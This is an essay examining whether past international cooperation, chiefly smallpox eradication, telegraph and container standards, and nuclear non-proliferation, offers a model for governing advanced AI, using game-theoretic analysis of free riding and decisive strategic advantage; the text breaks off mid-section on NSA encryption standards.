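# Whether past human cooperation, such as disease eradication and international standards, is a guide to governing advanced AI

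## What would it mean for a past success to be a guide to AI?

States have sometimes cooperated against dangers that none of them could remove alone. They eradicated smallpox, agreed to phase out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, and kept the number of nuclear-armed countries well below what American officials feared in the 1960s. Supporters of international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) take this record as evidence that governments can do something similar for AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, made this argument in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), an essay for TIME magazine. They wrote that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

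Other supporters cite other cases. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), adds the ozone layer and climate change in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), and argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. In July 2026 the GCSP hosted the launch of *The essential convergence* (2026), a report that looks for lessons in the Red Cross, the landmine ban and arms control. Not all of these cases are clear successes. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, wrote in *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006) that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, might not reduce global emissions at all, even if its members fully implemented it. He also thought that smallpox and the ozone layer had been relatively easy problems,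 and that many of the remaining ones would be harder.

The main objection to the argument from precedent is that a country might gain much more by cheating on AI cooperation than it could in cases like smallpox eradication. Letting smallpox linger gave a country no power over its neighbours, but building far more capable AI than anyone else might give it a *decisive strategic advantage* over all its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the leader could hold or even widen the gap. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was an enormous lead, but it does not meet the definition because it ended with the Soviet test of 1949.

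International relations are anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage could turn that anarchy into a hierarchy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Greminger quotes Donald Trump putting the same thought more bluntly: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." If that is right, a government has unusually strong reasons to break an agreement and to fear that others will. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that cooperation can itself lower the risk that an opponent gets a decisive advantage, so a government that fears losing the race has some reason to want an agreement. This reply holds only if the opponent keeps the agreement.

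### Four tasks under one name

"Governing AI" can require a state to do quite different things, and proposals tend to combine them. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes a proposal from Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). A government could accept some of these measures and refuse others.

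The least demanding task is to agree on common technical standards for describing, testing and auditing AI systems, because a state gives up very little by adopting a common test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats standardisation as one process among several, alongside building scientific consensus, auditing, incentives and verification (checking that other parties keep an agreement).

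States may also share safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety information. It argues that certain safety advances offer little competitive edge. But a technique that made a system both safer and more useful would give its inventor an edge, and a government might prefer to keep it to itself.

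Keeping dangerous systems from spreading is more demanding. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. Such a protocol would restrain third parties without limiting what the two powers themselves could build.

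Limiting what the leading powers themselves build is a different task. A strong version would be the moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines. The objection about decisive advantage applies mostly to such limits, and little to a common testing protocol.

A precedent may fit one task and not another. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is decent evidence that rivals can work together to stop a technology from spreading. It is much weaker evidence that they will stop developing the technology themselves, since the treaty let five nuclear powers keep their weapons. Anyone who cites "nuclear weapons" as a successful precedent for governing AI should say whether they mean limiting the technology's spread or stopping its development.

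### Public goods and free riding

Barrett's framework for explaining why some efforts succeed begins with the idea of a public good. One person's use of a public good leaves no less of it for others, and nobody can be excluded from it. Barrett's 2006 chapter gives the example of a meteor shower, which any number of people can watch. A *global public good* benefits every country, whether or not it helped to pay, so countries are tempted to *free ride*, or enjoy the good while leaving others to pay for it. A state can tax its people to pay for public goods, but no authority can do the same to states, so they must supply global public goods voluntarily. *Defection* here means breaking an agreement, or staying outside it, for one's own gain.

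The problem is worse for some goods than for others. Suppose a project either happens or does not, and costs C. Let B₁ be its benefit to the country that gains most, B₂ the benefit to the next, and so on down to B_N. If B₁ > C, the country with the most to gain will probably go ahead alone, as the United States did with polio vaccines. If B₁ < C < B₁ + B₂ + … + B_N, the project is worthwhile for the group but not for any country alone, so countries have to pool their contributions. Barrett's example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Some AI safety research may well be like the vaccines, because a country with a large AI industry could find it worth funding on its own, and everyone could use the published results.

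Other public goods are *weakest-link goods*, whose supply depends on the country that does least. Disease eradication is the standard case, since one country with a surviving outbreak undoes the work of the rest. Keeping a dangerous AI model out of circulation is similar, because a single leaked copy may be enough to defeat the effort. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) has separate chapters on weakest links, mutual restraint and common standards. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) points out that weakest-link goods give each nation a reason to care about the stability of all the others, since a failed state can be the weak link.

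### Three games

Game theory helps distinguish problems that look alike. In the tables below, the United States and Canada each choose between two actions. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the United States, and the second is the payoff to Canada. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

Suppose the two countries must decide which side of the road to drive on.

| | Canada drives on the right | Canada drives on the left |
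|---|---|---|
| **US drives on the right** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **US drives on the left** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a *coordination game*, in which each side does best by making the same choice as the other. Nobody gains by defecting, so the arrangement needs no inspectors or penalties. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to cut accidents in traffic with its neighbours, and Barrett notes that countries can take such decisions unilaterally. Many technical standards work in roughly this way, although countries can still get stuck with a poor one.

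Now suppose, as in Barrett's own example, that both countries pollute the Great Lakes and each must decide whether to pay for a clean-up.

| | Canada cleans up | Canada pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **US cleans up** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **US pollutes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Canada cleans up, the United States gets 3 by polluting and 2 by cleaning up. If Canada pollutes, the United States gets 1 by polluting and 0 by cleaning up. The United States does better by polluting either way, and the same is true for Canada, so both pollute and get 1 each when they could have had 2. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they both cooperated.

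When the two countries face this choice repeatedly, they can resolve the dilemma by agreeing that each will clean up only as long as the other does. To deter cheating, this threat must be severe enough that a cheater ends up worse off. It must also be credible, meaning that the injured country does better by carrying it out than by ignoring the cheating. With two countries it often is credible, because a country whose partner has gone back to polluting has no reason to keep cleaning up. As more countries join the agreement, punishing one cheat harms the others more, and the threat weakens. The remedy also assumes that the injured country can still respond.

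For the last game, suppose that an infectious disease circulates in both countries, and each must decide whether to eliminate it at home.

| | Canada eliminates | Canada does not |
|---|---|---|
| **US eliminates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US does not** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both eliminate the disease, both can stop vaccinating, which is the best result for each. A country that eliminates it alone bears the cost and must go on vaccinating against imported cases. This is an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma: each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to defect if it does not. (Barrett files this case under coordination games. The narrower name is useful here because one of the two stable outcomes is plainly better, and the other is safer.)

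In an assurance game, each country's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will cooperate. Let p be the probability the United States assigns to Canada eliminating the disease. Eliminating is then worth 3p to the United States, and holding back is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so eliminating is the better choice when p is above one half. If eliminating alone were worth −2 instead of 0, p would have to exceed three quarters. In the prisoner's dilemma above, confidence doesn't change the choice, because polluting is worth one point more at every value of p.

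The clean-up and disease tables differ only in which result is best for a player. In the prisoner's dilemma it is to defect while the other cooperates, whereas in the assurance game it is for both to cooperate. The same activity can be either game. Barrett observes that eradication becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the last infected country would not find it worthwhile to eliminate the disease even after every other country had done so.

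Much of the argument over limits on frontier AI is about which of these two tables applies. A state faces a prisoner's dilemma if its best outcome is to build superintelligence while its rivals hold back. But if it would also run a serious risk of losing control of the system, it may prefer mutual restraint to winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models this choice and finds four possible strategic worlds, labeled Safe Harmony, Trust, Subversion and Preemption. The crucial variable is the estimated harm from losing control, and a smaller prize for the winner strengthens the self-interested case for a moratorium.

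### What an analogy can do short of supplying a model

Even a precedent with the wrong payoffs may be worth studying. The best evidence on how scholars use such precedents is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly used the nuclear case. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with nuclear history or theory, works that made no recommendations for AI, and works that only asked for existing law to cover particular military uses. The review therefore mostly misses writers who thought the comparison not worth pursuing, so it shows how people use the analogy but is poor evidence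 of how often the analogy holds.

The 43 works fall into four problem areas. The first is the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists such as Leó Szilárd tried to prevent the danger before a bomb existed. The second is international security and strategy. The third is international institutions and agreements, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, is often used as a model. The fourth uses nuclear power safety rules as a model for regulation within a single country, which has little to do with cooperation between rivals.

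Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is software, it develops quickly, private companies lead it, outsiders struggle to monitor it, and no event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy is still largely useful, because scholars want more from it than a template.

One way to use a past case as a guide to AI is to borrow concepts from it. Nuclear deterrence rests on each side's ability to destroy the other, and some strategists have adapted that logic to a world in which each power could sabotage the other's AI projects. Other researchers combined theories of arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety can raise the total risk by encouraging faster deployment of immature systems. Neither idea depends on AI closely resembling nuclear weapons.

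Scholars also draw warnings from past attempts at cooperation. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. An AI treaty that froze one country's lead could meet similar opposition. US attempts to cooperate with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety show that sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Cooperation on AI safety research may therefore be harder than some people expect.

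The history also widens the range of options that people will discuss. Serious officials in the 1940s considered handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international monopoly, which makes it harder to dismiss comparable ideas for AI as absurd. This last use is the weakest as evidence, because it shows only that statesmen once found the plan thinkable, and the plan failed. Several of the scholars in the review acknowledge that the method is limited because there was one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with different choices.

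Comparing AI with several technologies helps show which features matter for governance. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer concluded that nuclear-style governance suits AI if it threatens broad harm, takes great resources to build and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. If AI turned out to pose minimal risks, the internet's looser arrangements, led by private bodies, would be a better guide. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to build, Vermeer looked to genetic engineering, where scientists in the 1970s paused risky experiments until they had agreed on safeguards. Encryption is a warning, because American export controls failed to keep it from determined users abroad and probably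 cost American software firms business. Vermeer also warned that controlling physical equipment may fail if developers can eventually create dangerous models on general-purpose computers, which would make the nuclear precedent much less useful.

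## How was smallpox eradicated while the Cold War went on?

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught its most common form and left many survivors with permanent scars. By the 1950s vaccination had largely ended its spread in Europe and North America, but the disease was still common in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. It killed about two million people in 1967, but a little over ten years later there were no cases anywhere.

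A country *eliminates* a disease by stopping its spread within its borders. The world *eradicates* the disease once every country has done so, and people can then stop vaccinating. Of seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, only the one against smallpox has succeeded, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS and the Brookings Institution, both Washington think tanks, chose smallpox to open a series on cooperation between rivals because they wanted lessons that the United States and China could use.

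### The campaign, from 1953 to 1980

The first proposal to eradicate smallpox failed. Brock Chisholm, the first head of the World Health Organization (WHO), urged its member states to adopt it in 1953, but a number of them objected that eradication was not technically feasible. This account comes from *Control and Eradication*, a chapter by Miller, Barrett and D. A. Henderson, the American epidemiologist who later ran the smallpox campaign. In 1955 the WHO set out to eradicate malaria instead, with heavy American funding.

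The Soviet Union made the next attempt. It had walked out of the WHO in the late 1940s, and its first delegation to the organisation's annual assembly arrived in Minneapolis in May 1958. Viktor Zhdanov, the deputy health minister, opened by quoting Thomas Jefferson's letter to Edward Jenner, the discoverer of the smallpox vaccine, according to the historian Erez Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010). Zhdanov then proposed compulsory vaccination in every country where smallpox still circulated, and predicted that the disease would be eradicated within a decade. The Soviet Union promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

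The American delegation showed little enthusiasm. In 1959 the assembly unanimously resolved that worldwide eradication was urgent but set aside no special funds. For several years the programme had between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field. About 30 countries still stopped transmission over the next seven years, according to Miller and colleagues. China also eliminated smallpox without international help, and was not a member of the WHO when the main campaign began.

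American policy changed in May 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States was ready to work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975". The announcement committed no money, and the argument over who would pay came a year later.

Marcolino Candau, the WHO's director-general, was a malaria specialist who feared that a second failed eradication campaign would ruin the organisation's reputation. He asked for $2.4 million for smallpox in the 1967 budget, as part of a 16% increase in the WHO's total spending. When rich countries complained, he offered to cut the smallpox money. Manela interprets the request as a bargaining move to make the United States pay for the campaign separately if it wanted one. A year after Johnson's pledge, the United States proposed a lower budget, as did France, even though the budget included money for the campaign.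 But delegates from developing countries took Candau's request at face value and liked it. They helped defeat the French and American proposals, and the full sum passed by only a few votes, the narrowest margin for any budget in the WHO's history.

The intensified programme began in 1967 under Henderson. Its staff worked through the Nigerian civil war, Bangladesh's war of independence and the conflicts in the Horn of Africa, often by negotiating access with the armed groups. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. An independent commission certified in December 1979 that smallpox was gone, and the assembly declared it eradicated in 1980.

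### Why Moscow and Washington took part

The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year across its long southern borders, so it had to keep vaccinating its population. Zhdanov argued that one coordinated campaign would cost much less than having every country pay for vaccination indefinitely. The Soviet Union also had political motives. It had no role in the malaria programme, which Soviet officials saw, with some justification in Manela's view, as a way for the United States to gain influence in the developing world. A Soviet-inspired smallpox campaign would show off Soviet medicine and challenge that influence.

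This rivalry also explains why the United States held back at first. American officials thought that if the Soviets wanted to cooperate on health, they could join the malaria programme. By the early 1960s, however, that programme was plainly falling short, and American epidemiologists had begun to consider smallpox the better target. The White House adopted their view when it became politically useful. The Vietnam War was damaging the country's reputation, the United Nations had declared 1965 International Cooperation Year, and the administration needed something to announce. Smallpox eradication was cheap and uncontroversial. To sceptics at home, officials argued instead that disease and poverty bred communism.

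The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine, most of them directly to the countries that needed them. At the start, it was the only country with the infrastructure to produce vaccine on this scale. International spending on the campaign came to $98 million. About a third of that came from the budgets of the WHO and other international bodies, to which the United States was the largest contributor, and the United States paid another $25 million directly. According to CSIS, 40 other countries gave $28 million in cash or in kind.

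The United States also sent more than 100 technical staff, including Henderson, whose salary it continued to pay. People from 73 countries worked for the programme, but local health workers did most of the work and made up the great majority of its more than 150,000 field staff.

Soviet officials initially objected to an American director, since the campaign had been their idea. Henderson recalled that the head of the Soviet delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, said they had checked him out and would support him fully. When some Soviet vaccine was substandard, Henderson raised the problem in private and told WHO colleagues not to discuss such matters openly. He briefed both delegations before each annual assembly, and he relied on American and Soviet diplomats abroad to put pressure on slow health ministries. By his account, Cold War politics intruded only once, when the Soviet co-author of the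 final report insisted on leaving out a quotation from the dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela thinks Henderson made the relationship sound smoother than it was, and finds evidence in the archives that it was more fragile.

CSIS credits three things for the cooperation: the WHO acted as go-between, the work suited each superpower's own interests, and health experts were free to work without much political interference. Manela's research supports all three. The WHO gave the rivals a neutral place to work and could take credit that neither would have conceded to the other.

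But the experts' freedom is harder to copy than CSIS implies. According to Manela, leaders on both sides lost interest after approving the programme, partly because they could not easily use it to pressure other governments, as Johnson had tried to do with food aid to India. Officials left the doctors alone because little of strategic value was at stake. American and Chinese leaders are unlikely to give their technical staff the same freedom over frontier AI, although they might on some narrow topics in AI safety.

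### Finding cases instead of vaccinating everyone

Zhdanov had wanted to vaccinate everyone in the affected countries. That proved impractical, and the programme soon turned to *surveillance and containment*, also known as ring vaccination. Health workers searched for new outbreaks, isolated the patients, and vaccinated the people living around them. If they reached everyone a patient might have infected, the outbreak ended, even if many people elsewhere in the country were unvaccinated.

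The method worked because smallpox had some unusual features. The virus had no animal host, so it could not survive in wildlife and return later, as yellow fever does. Almost everyone without immunity who caught it developed a rash that a health worker could recognise without a laboratory, and only people with symptoms passed it on. It also spread slowly enough for a team to arrive in time to contain an outbreak.

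The vaccine also made eradication easier. One dose protected a person almost at once, and for at least five to ten years. The freeze-dried version stayed effective in hot places without refrigeration, and a new two-pronged needle made it easier to give, according to the Center for Global Development's account of the campaign.

Some of the campaign's methods were harsh. Because one surviving outbreak could undo its progress, the staff could not simply accept a refusal. They persuaded, paid or threatened people who refused, and in a few cases vaccinated them by force. One American doctor described leading a team that broke into a tribal leader's home in India at night and vaccinated him after a violent struggle. Such raids were rare, and no broad movement against the vaccine appeared in any of the countries where the campaign worked.

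### Barrett's eradication game

The biology of smallpox made eradication possible, but each government still had to want it. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* (2003) combines the mathematics of epidemics with game theory to work out when governments will want to eradicate a disease.

The model starts with the *basic reproductive rate*, R₀, which is the average number of people that one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Suppose that a fraction p of the population is immune. Only the remaining 1 − p can catch the disease, so each case now leads to R = (1 − p)R₀ new ones. The disease dies out if R is below one, which means that p must exceed

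1 − 1/R₀.

For polio, Barrett puts R₀ at about 6. The threshold is then 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. If five out of every six people are immune, someone who would have infected six others infects only one on average, and any further vaccination makes the disease decline. For measles, R₀ can be more than twice as high, which pushes the threshold above 91%. Smallpox had an especially low R₀, so its threshold was lower. (The formula assumes that people mix evenly and that the vaccine always works. Ring vaccination could succeed with less coverage because it protected the people most likely to be infected next.)

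People acting on their own will not reach the threshold if vaccination has any drawback, such as a small risk of side effects. At the threshold the disease is disappearing, so an unvaccinated person faces almost no danger and has no selfish reason to accept that drawback. Governments therefore have to intervene to reach the threshold.

Eradication is a weakest-link good, meaning that its success depends on the least protected country. Suppose a disease has a threshold of 83%, and nine of ten equally sized countries have immunised 95% of their people while the tenth has immunised 70%. The average is 92.5%, well above the threshold, but the disease survives in the tenth country and can spread from there.

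So each government's choice depends on what the others do, as in the earlier example of the United States and Canada. A country pays for elimination once, but it saves permanently on vaccination only if every other country eliminates the disease too.

Barrett shows that when all countries are alike and costs and benefits fall within a certain range, there are two stable outcomes. Either every country keeps the disease at a moderate level indefinitely, or every country eliminates it. This is an assurance game, in which governments that trust one another to eliminate the disease can reach the better outcome without enforcement.

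The incentives can be worse for the last infected country. Suppose elimination would cost it 10 and bring benefits of 6 at home and 500 abroad. The world would gain 506 for an outlay of 10, but the country would lose 4, so it does not eliminate the disease. Its neighbours' success even weakens its motive, because fewer infections now cross its borders. This turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. To change the country's decision, the others would have to pay it more than 4. They could pay far more and still benefit, but each may free ride on the rest.

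Barrett applied this reasoning to smallpox in a later paper. Rich countries and most poor ones had strong reasons to want eradication. India's extra costs were about $17 million a year, and estimates of its annual benefits ranged from less than $150 million to more than $700 million. India had launched its own programme soon after the 1959 resolution, but it failed mainly for administrative reasons. India lacked an effective strategy and the organisation to carry it out. Outsiders could provide both, which is much easier than persuading a government to act against its own interests.

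### An excellent bargain that few would pay for

Barrett's estimates of the ratio of benefits to costs for smallpox eradication differ widely. *Global Disease Eradication* puts it at about 90:1, and *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) at over 400:1.

The higher figure can easily be reproduced from Barrett's *Eradication versus control* (2004). Eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year in avoided illness and vaccinations. At a discount rate of 3%, which makes future savings count for less than present ones, a permanent saving of that size is worth $1.35 billion ÷ 0.03, or $45 billion. International donors spent about $100 million, so the ratio is 450:1.

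Barrett does not show how the 90:1 ratio was calculated. The ratio depends heavily on which costs are counted, and also on the discount rate. Miller and colleagues get 483:1 when they count only international spending, but 159:1 when they include the roughly $200 million that the infected countries spent themselves. Barrett's annual saving gives exactly 90:1 if total costs are $300 million and the discount rate is 5%, though Barrett may have calculated it differently.

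Even 90:1 is an excellent return, but the higher ratio is probably closer to the truth for judging the decision to eradicate, because the relevant cost is what countries spent beyond what they would have spent on smallpox anyway. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of what malaria campaigns can learn from smallpox, quotes Henderson as saying that, with few exceptions, the infected countries spent little more on controlling the disease than they had before.

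The United States could have justified paying for the whole eradication campaign by itself. Barrett uses an estimate that eradication saved the country about $150 million a year, mostly the cost of vaccinating Americans and the working time they lost to vaccination and its side effects. Those savings are worth $5 billion at a 3% discount rate, or 50 times the entire international cost. CSIS gives a much lower figure for American spending on smallpox control, $15–20 million a year. Even at that rate, the $32 million the United States spent on eradication paid for itself in about two years.

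But money was always short. In the programme's first seven years, donors gave a total of less than $200,000 a year in cash. Donations stayed small even after the campaign had proved eradication feasible, and the programme met its needs only because other countries, especially Sweden, contributed.

Barrett offers two explanations. The United States may have hoped that others would pay, or thought it unfair to bear the whole cost of something that benefited everyone. The benefits were also spread so thinly within each country that, although nobody opposed eradication, no group stood to gain enough to lobby hard for it.

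The campaign also needed luck. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods suggested that eradication may have been possible only because of a pause in Sudan's long civil war, which the WHO had no power to bring about. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* concludes from Barrett's work that if countries found it this hard to cooperate when they all stood to benefit, they will find it much harder when their interests diverge. That seems right about money. But the campaign also suffered from a lack of attention, which might not be a problem with a danger that frightened leaders more.

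### Malaria, polio and Guinea worm

The malaria campaign failed even though it cost over $2 billion, about 20 times what international donors spent on smallpox. Mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite from person to person, and the WHO planned to kill them by spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. The more DDT people used, the more resistant the mosquitoes became. Smallpox is not spread by insects, so its campaign avoided this problem. Political support cannot explain why one campaign succeeded and the other failed, since the United States backed malaria eradication earlier and more generously.

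Polio looked more promising when the WHO's members resolved to eradicate it in 1988. Mass vaccination cut the number of children paralysed each day from about 1,000 that year to fewer than four in 2003. The WHO then expected to reach zero around 2005. By the time of the CSIS study, published long after 2005, the programme had reduced cases by 99.9% and spent more than $18 billion, and was still running.

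Politics caused part of the delay, as one local administration set back a campaign that most of the world supported. In 2004 leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano refused to take part in a national polio vaccination drive, claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that caused infertility. Polio spread across Nigeria and then to ten other African countries, as well as Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Indonesia. WHO officials eventually persuaded the Kano leaders to rejoin, but by then health workers had to run emergency vaccination programmes in areas with more than 300 million people.

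Polio is also harder to find than smallpox because infected people can spread it without showing symptoms. In Sudan, one strain circulated undetected for more than three years, although the country's surveillance met the official standards throughout.

The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that occasionally regains its strength and starts new outbreaks. Miller and colleagues therefore doubted that countries could ever stop vaccinating. If they can't, they will never collect most of the savings that made eradicating smallpox such a bargain. Barrett was more optimistic in 2004. He calculated that the United States would gain enough from eradicating polio to pay for the whole effort, as it had from eradicating smallpox, but he assumed that vaccination would end.

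The campaign to eradicate Guinea worm disease depends more on charity and aid than on donors' self-interest. The parasite lives only in poor rural areas of the tropics, so rich countries save nothing by eradicating it. People catch it from contaminated drinking water, and there is no vaccine. Villages get rid of it through wells, water filters, education and treatment.

Health workers have come very close to eradicating Guinea worm. In 1991 the WHO's members set a target of eradication by 1995. They missed it, but there were only 25 cases in 2016 and 13 in 2022. Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues (2017), in *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*, point out that the cost per case is highest at this stage. Workers must keep searching large areas for a disease that hardly anyone has, and the WHO must certify that every country is free of it.

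None of these holdouts and delays gave one country power over another. Kano's refusal endangered its neighbours but gave Nigeria no advantage over them. A country that did not fight smallpox kept losing its own people to it, and a donor that gave nothing saved a few million dollars. The campaign is therefore good evidence that rivals can cooperate when a holdout mainly hurts itself, but much weaker evidence about limits on a technology that a holdout could use to dominate others. Smallpox did have military value as a weapon, and the Soviet Union kept developing that weapon in secret while its vaccine was helping to eradicate the disease.

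## Why do rival countries follow the same technical standards?

A country that abandons a shared technical standard hurts itself, because its equipment stops working with everyone else's. States that distrust one another have therefore followed common standards for more than 150 years, sometimes through wars. A country that let smallpox linger also mostly hurt its own people, but countries usually notice the harm from abandoning a standard sooner.

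### The telegraph union of 1865

In 1850 a telegram from France to the neighbouring German state of Baden had to stop at Strasbourg. A French operator wrote it out and handed it to a colleague from Baden, who translated it and sent it on over Baden's network. Prussia needed 15 agreements with other German states to run lines from Berlin to its own borders. These details come from *Paris, 1865* (2015), a history by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that grew out of the first telegraph treaty.

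Governments began with regional agreements. Prussia, Austria, Bavaria and Saxony formed a telegraph union in 1850, and France and four of its neighbours formed another in 1855. The unions' different rules still delayed messages between them. France invited the states of Europe to Paris to agree on a single system, and 20 took part. They decided by simple majority, with one vote each. Senior officials of the national telegraph services did the detailed work in 16 meetings. They took most of their text from the earlier agreements, and only 11 of the treaty's 63 articles were new.

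The treaty made Morse code the international telegraph alphabet and set common operating rules. It also let each government stop any telegram it considered dangerous to the state, so joining posed little risk to national security. Prussia and Denmark both signed, although they had been at war the year before. Prussia fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and the union continued through both wars.

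The treaty needed no inspectors to keep members using Morse code. A government that returned to its own system would have had to put copyists back at the border, and its own merchants and diplomats would have waited longer for their messages.

Prices were a harder problem. Carsten Tank Nielsen, the head of Norway's telegraph service, recalled in 1885 that before the union each administration had kept domestic rates low and charged as much as it could for foreign messages. A country in the middle of Europe could profit from this at the expense of one at the edge, such as Norway. According to ITU, the treaty therefore listed the charges in a published table, which made overcharging easy to spot.

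The union could also keep up with new technology because it put lasting commitments in the treaty and technical details in separate regulations that officials could revise more easily. ITU still works this way, and its membership has grown from 20 states to 194. A standard for testing AI systems would need a similar arrangement, since a test can become obsolete within months.

### Quarrels over whose standard wins

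Countries that want a common standard may still disagree about which one to choose. Suppose France and West Germany have each developed a system for colour television. Each earns most if the other adopts its system, and neither earns anything if they choose different ones.

| | West Germany uses the French system | West Germany uses the German system |
|---|---|---|
| **France uses the French system** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
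| **France uses the German system** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The first number is France's payoff. France will argue hard for its own system, but if both countries settle on the German one, France gets 2 by staying with it and 0 by leaving. The political scientist Arthur Stein called such arrangements self-enforcing in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982). Krasner argues in *Global Communications and National Power* that most disputes over international communications have been of this kind. States quarrelled over which shared outcome to choose, and the more powerful ones tended to get their way.

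The shipping container is an example of a dispute over standards that ended well. In the 1950s and 1960s, each shipping line and railway used its own boxes. Malcom McLean's company, which started the first modern container service in 1956, used 33-foot boxes, and its rival Matson used 24-foot ones. Some companies preferred to be incompatible, including the New York Central Railroad, which wanted containers that its customers could not send by the competing Pennsylvania Railroad, according to the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Setting the standard* (2018), a short history by the economist Marc Levinson.

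American engineers argued over container sizes for several years before the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took up the question in 1961. ISO is a private body whose members are national standards organisations, one per country. A committee of experts writes a draft, which passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. Nobody is obliged to use the resulting standard. The container committee met in New York, in several Western European countries and, in 1967, in the Soviet Union.

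The committee settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet. That left both American pioneers with boxes of the wrong size, and they took their complaints to the US Congress. But McLean made the agreement easier by letting everyone use his company's patented corner fittings for free. ISO approved a version of the design in June 1967, according to ANSI (2011), the American member of ISO. Container traffic then grew so fast that staying outside the standard made little sense. *The standardized container* reports that traffic at Rotterdam, Europe's largest port, rose from the equivalent of 150,000 twenty-foot containers in 1968 to 1,107,000 in 1974.

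The American government added some pressure by reserving shipping subsidies for vessels that could carry standard containers. So even a nominally voluntary standard may owe part of its success to government subsidies.

Efforts to standardise colour television went much worse. France had a system called SECAM, West Germany had one called PAL, and the United States had used a third, NTSC, since 1953. European governments tried to choose one system at meetings of ITU's radio committee in Vienna in 1965 and Oslo in 1966. Just before the Vienna meeting, France and the Soviet Union agreed to promote SECAM together. Neither meeting produced agreement on a single system. Most of Western Europe chose PAL, while France and most of the Soviet bloc chose SECAM, and for decades broadcasters had to convert programmes exchanged between the two groups.

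The table above fails to predict this because it gives both countries nothing if they differ. A country with its own system actually kept a large home market and some protection from foreign manufacturers. If this was worth 2.2 to each country, France would prefer keeping its own system (2.2) to joining the German one (2), and West Germany would likewise prefer its own. They would end up with 4.4 between them, instead of the 5 they would have had with a common system.

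A side payment could solve this. If both countries adopted the German system and West Germany paid France 0.5, each would have 2.5. Any payment between 0.2 and 0.8 would leave both better off than if they used separate systems. But President de Gaulle's government treated SECAM as a matter of national prestige, which is hard to compensate for with money.

AI standards could split along similar lines. Cronin warns in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* that countries that build on Chinese AI systems and standards may give Beijing lasting political leverage over them. If American officials believe this, they will value a separate American standard for its own sake, as France valued SECAM.

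### A standard that might hide an advantage

A government may also refuse a standard because it distrusts the country that proposed it. In 2013 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, published two encryption methods, Simon and Speck, for small devices with little computing power, such as sensors. American delegates asked ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), to adopt them as international standards.

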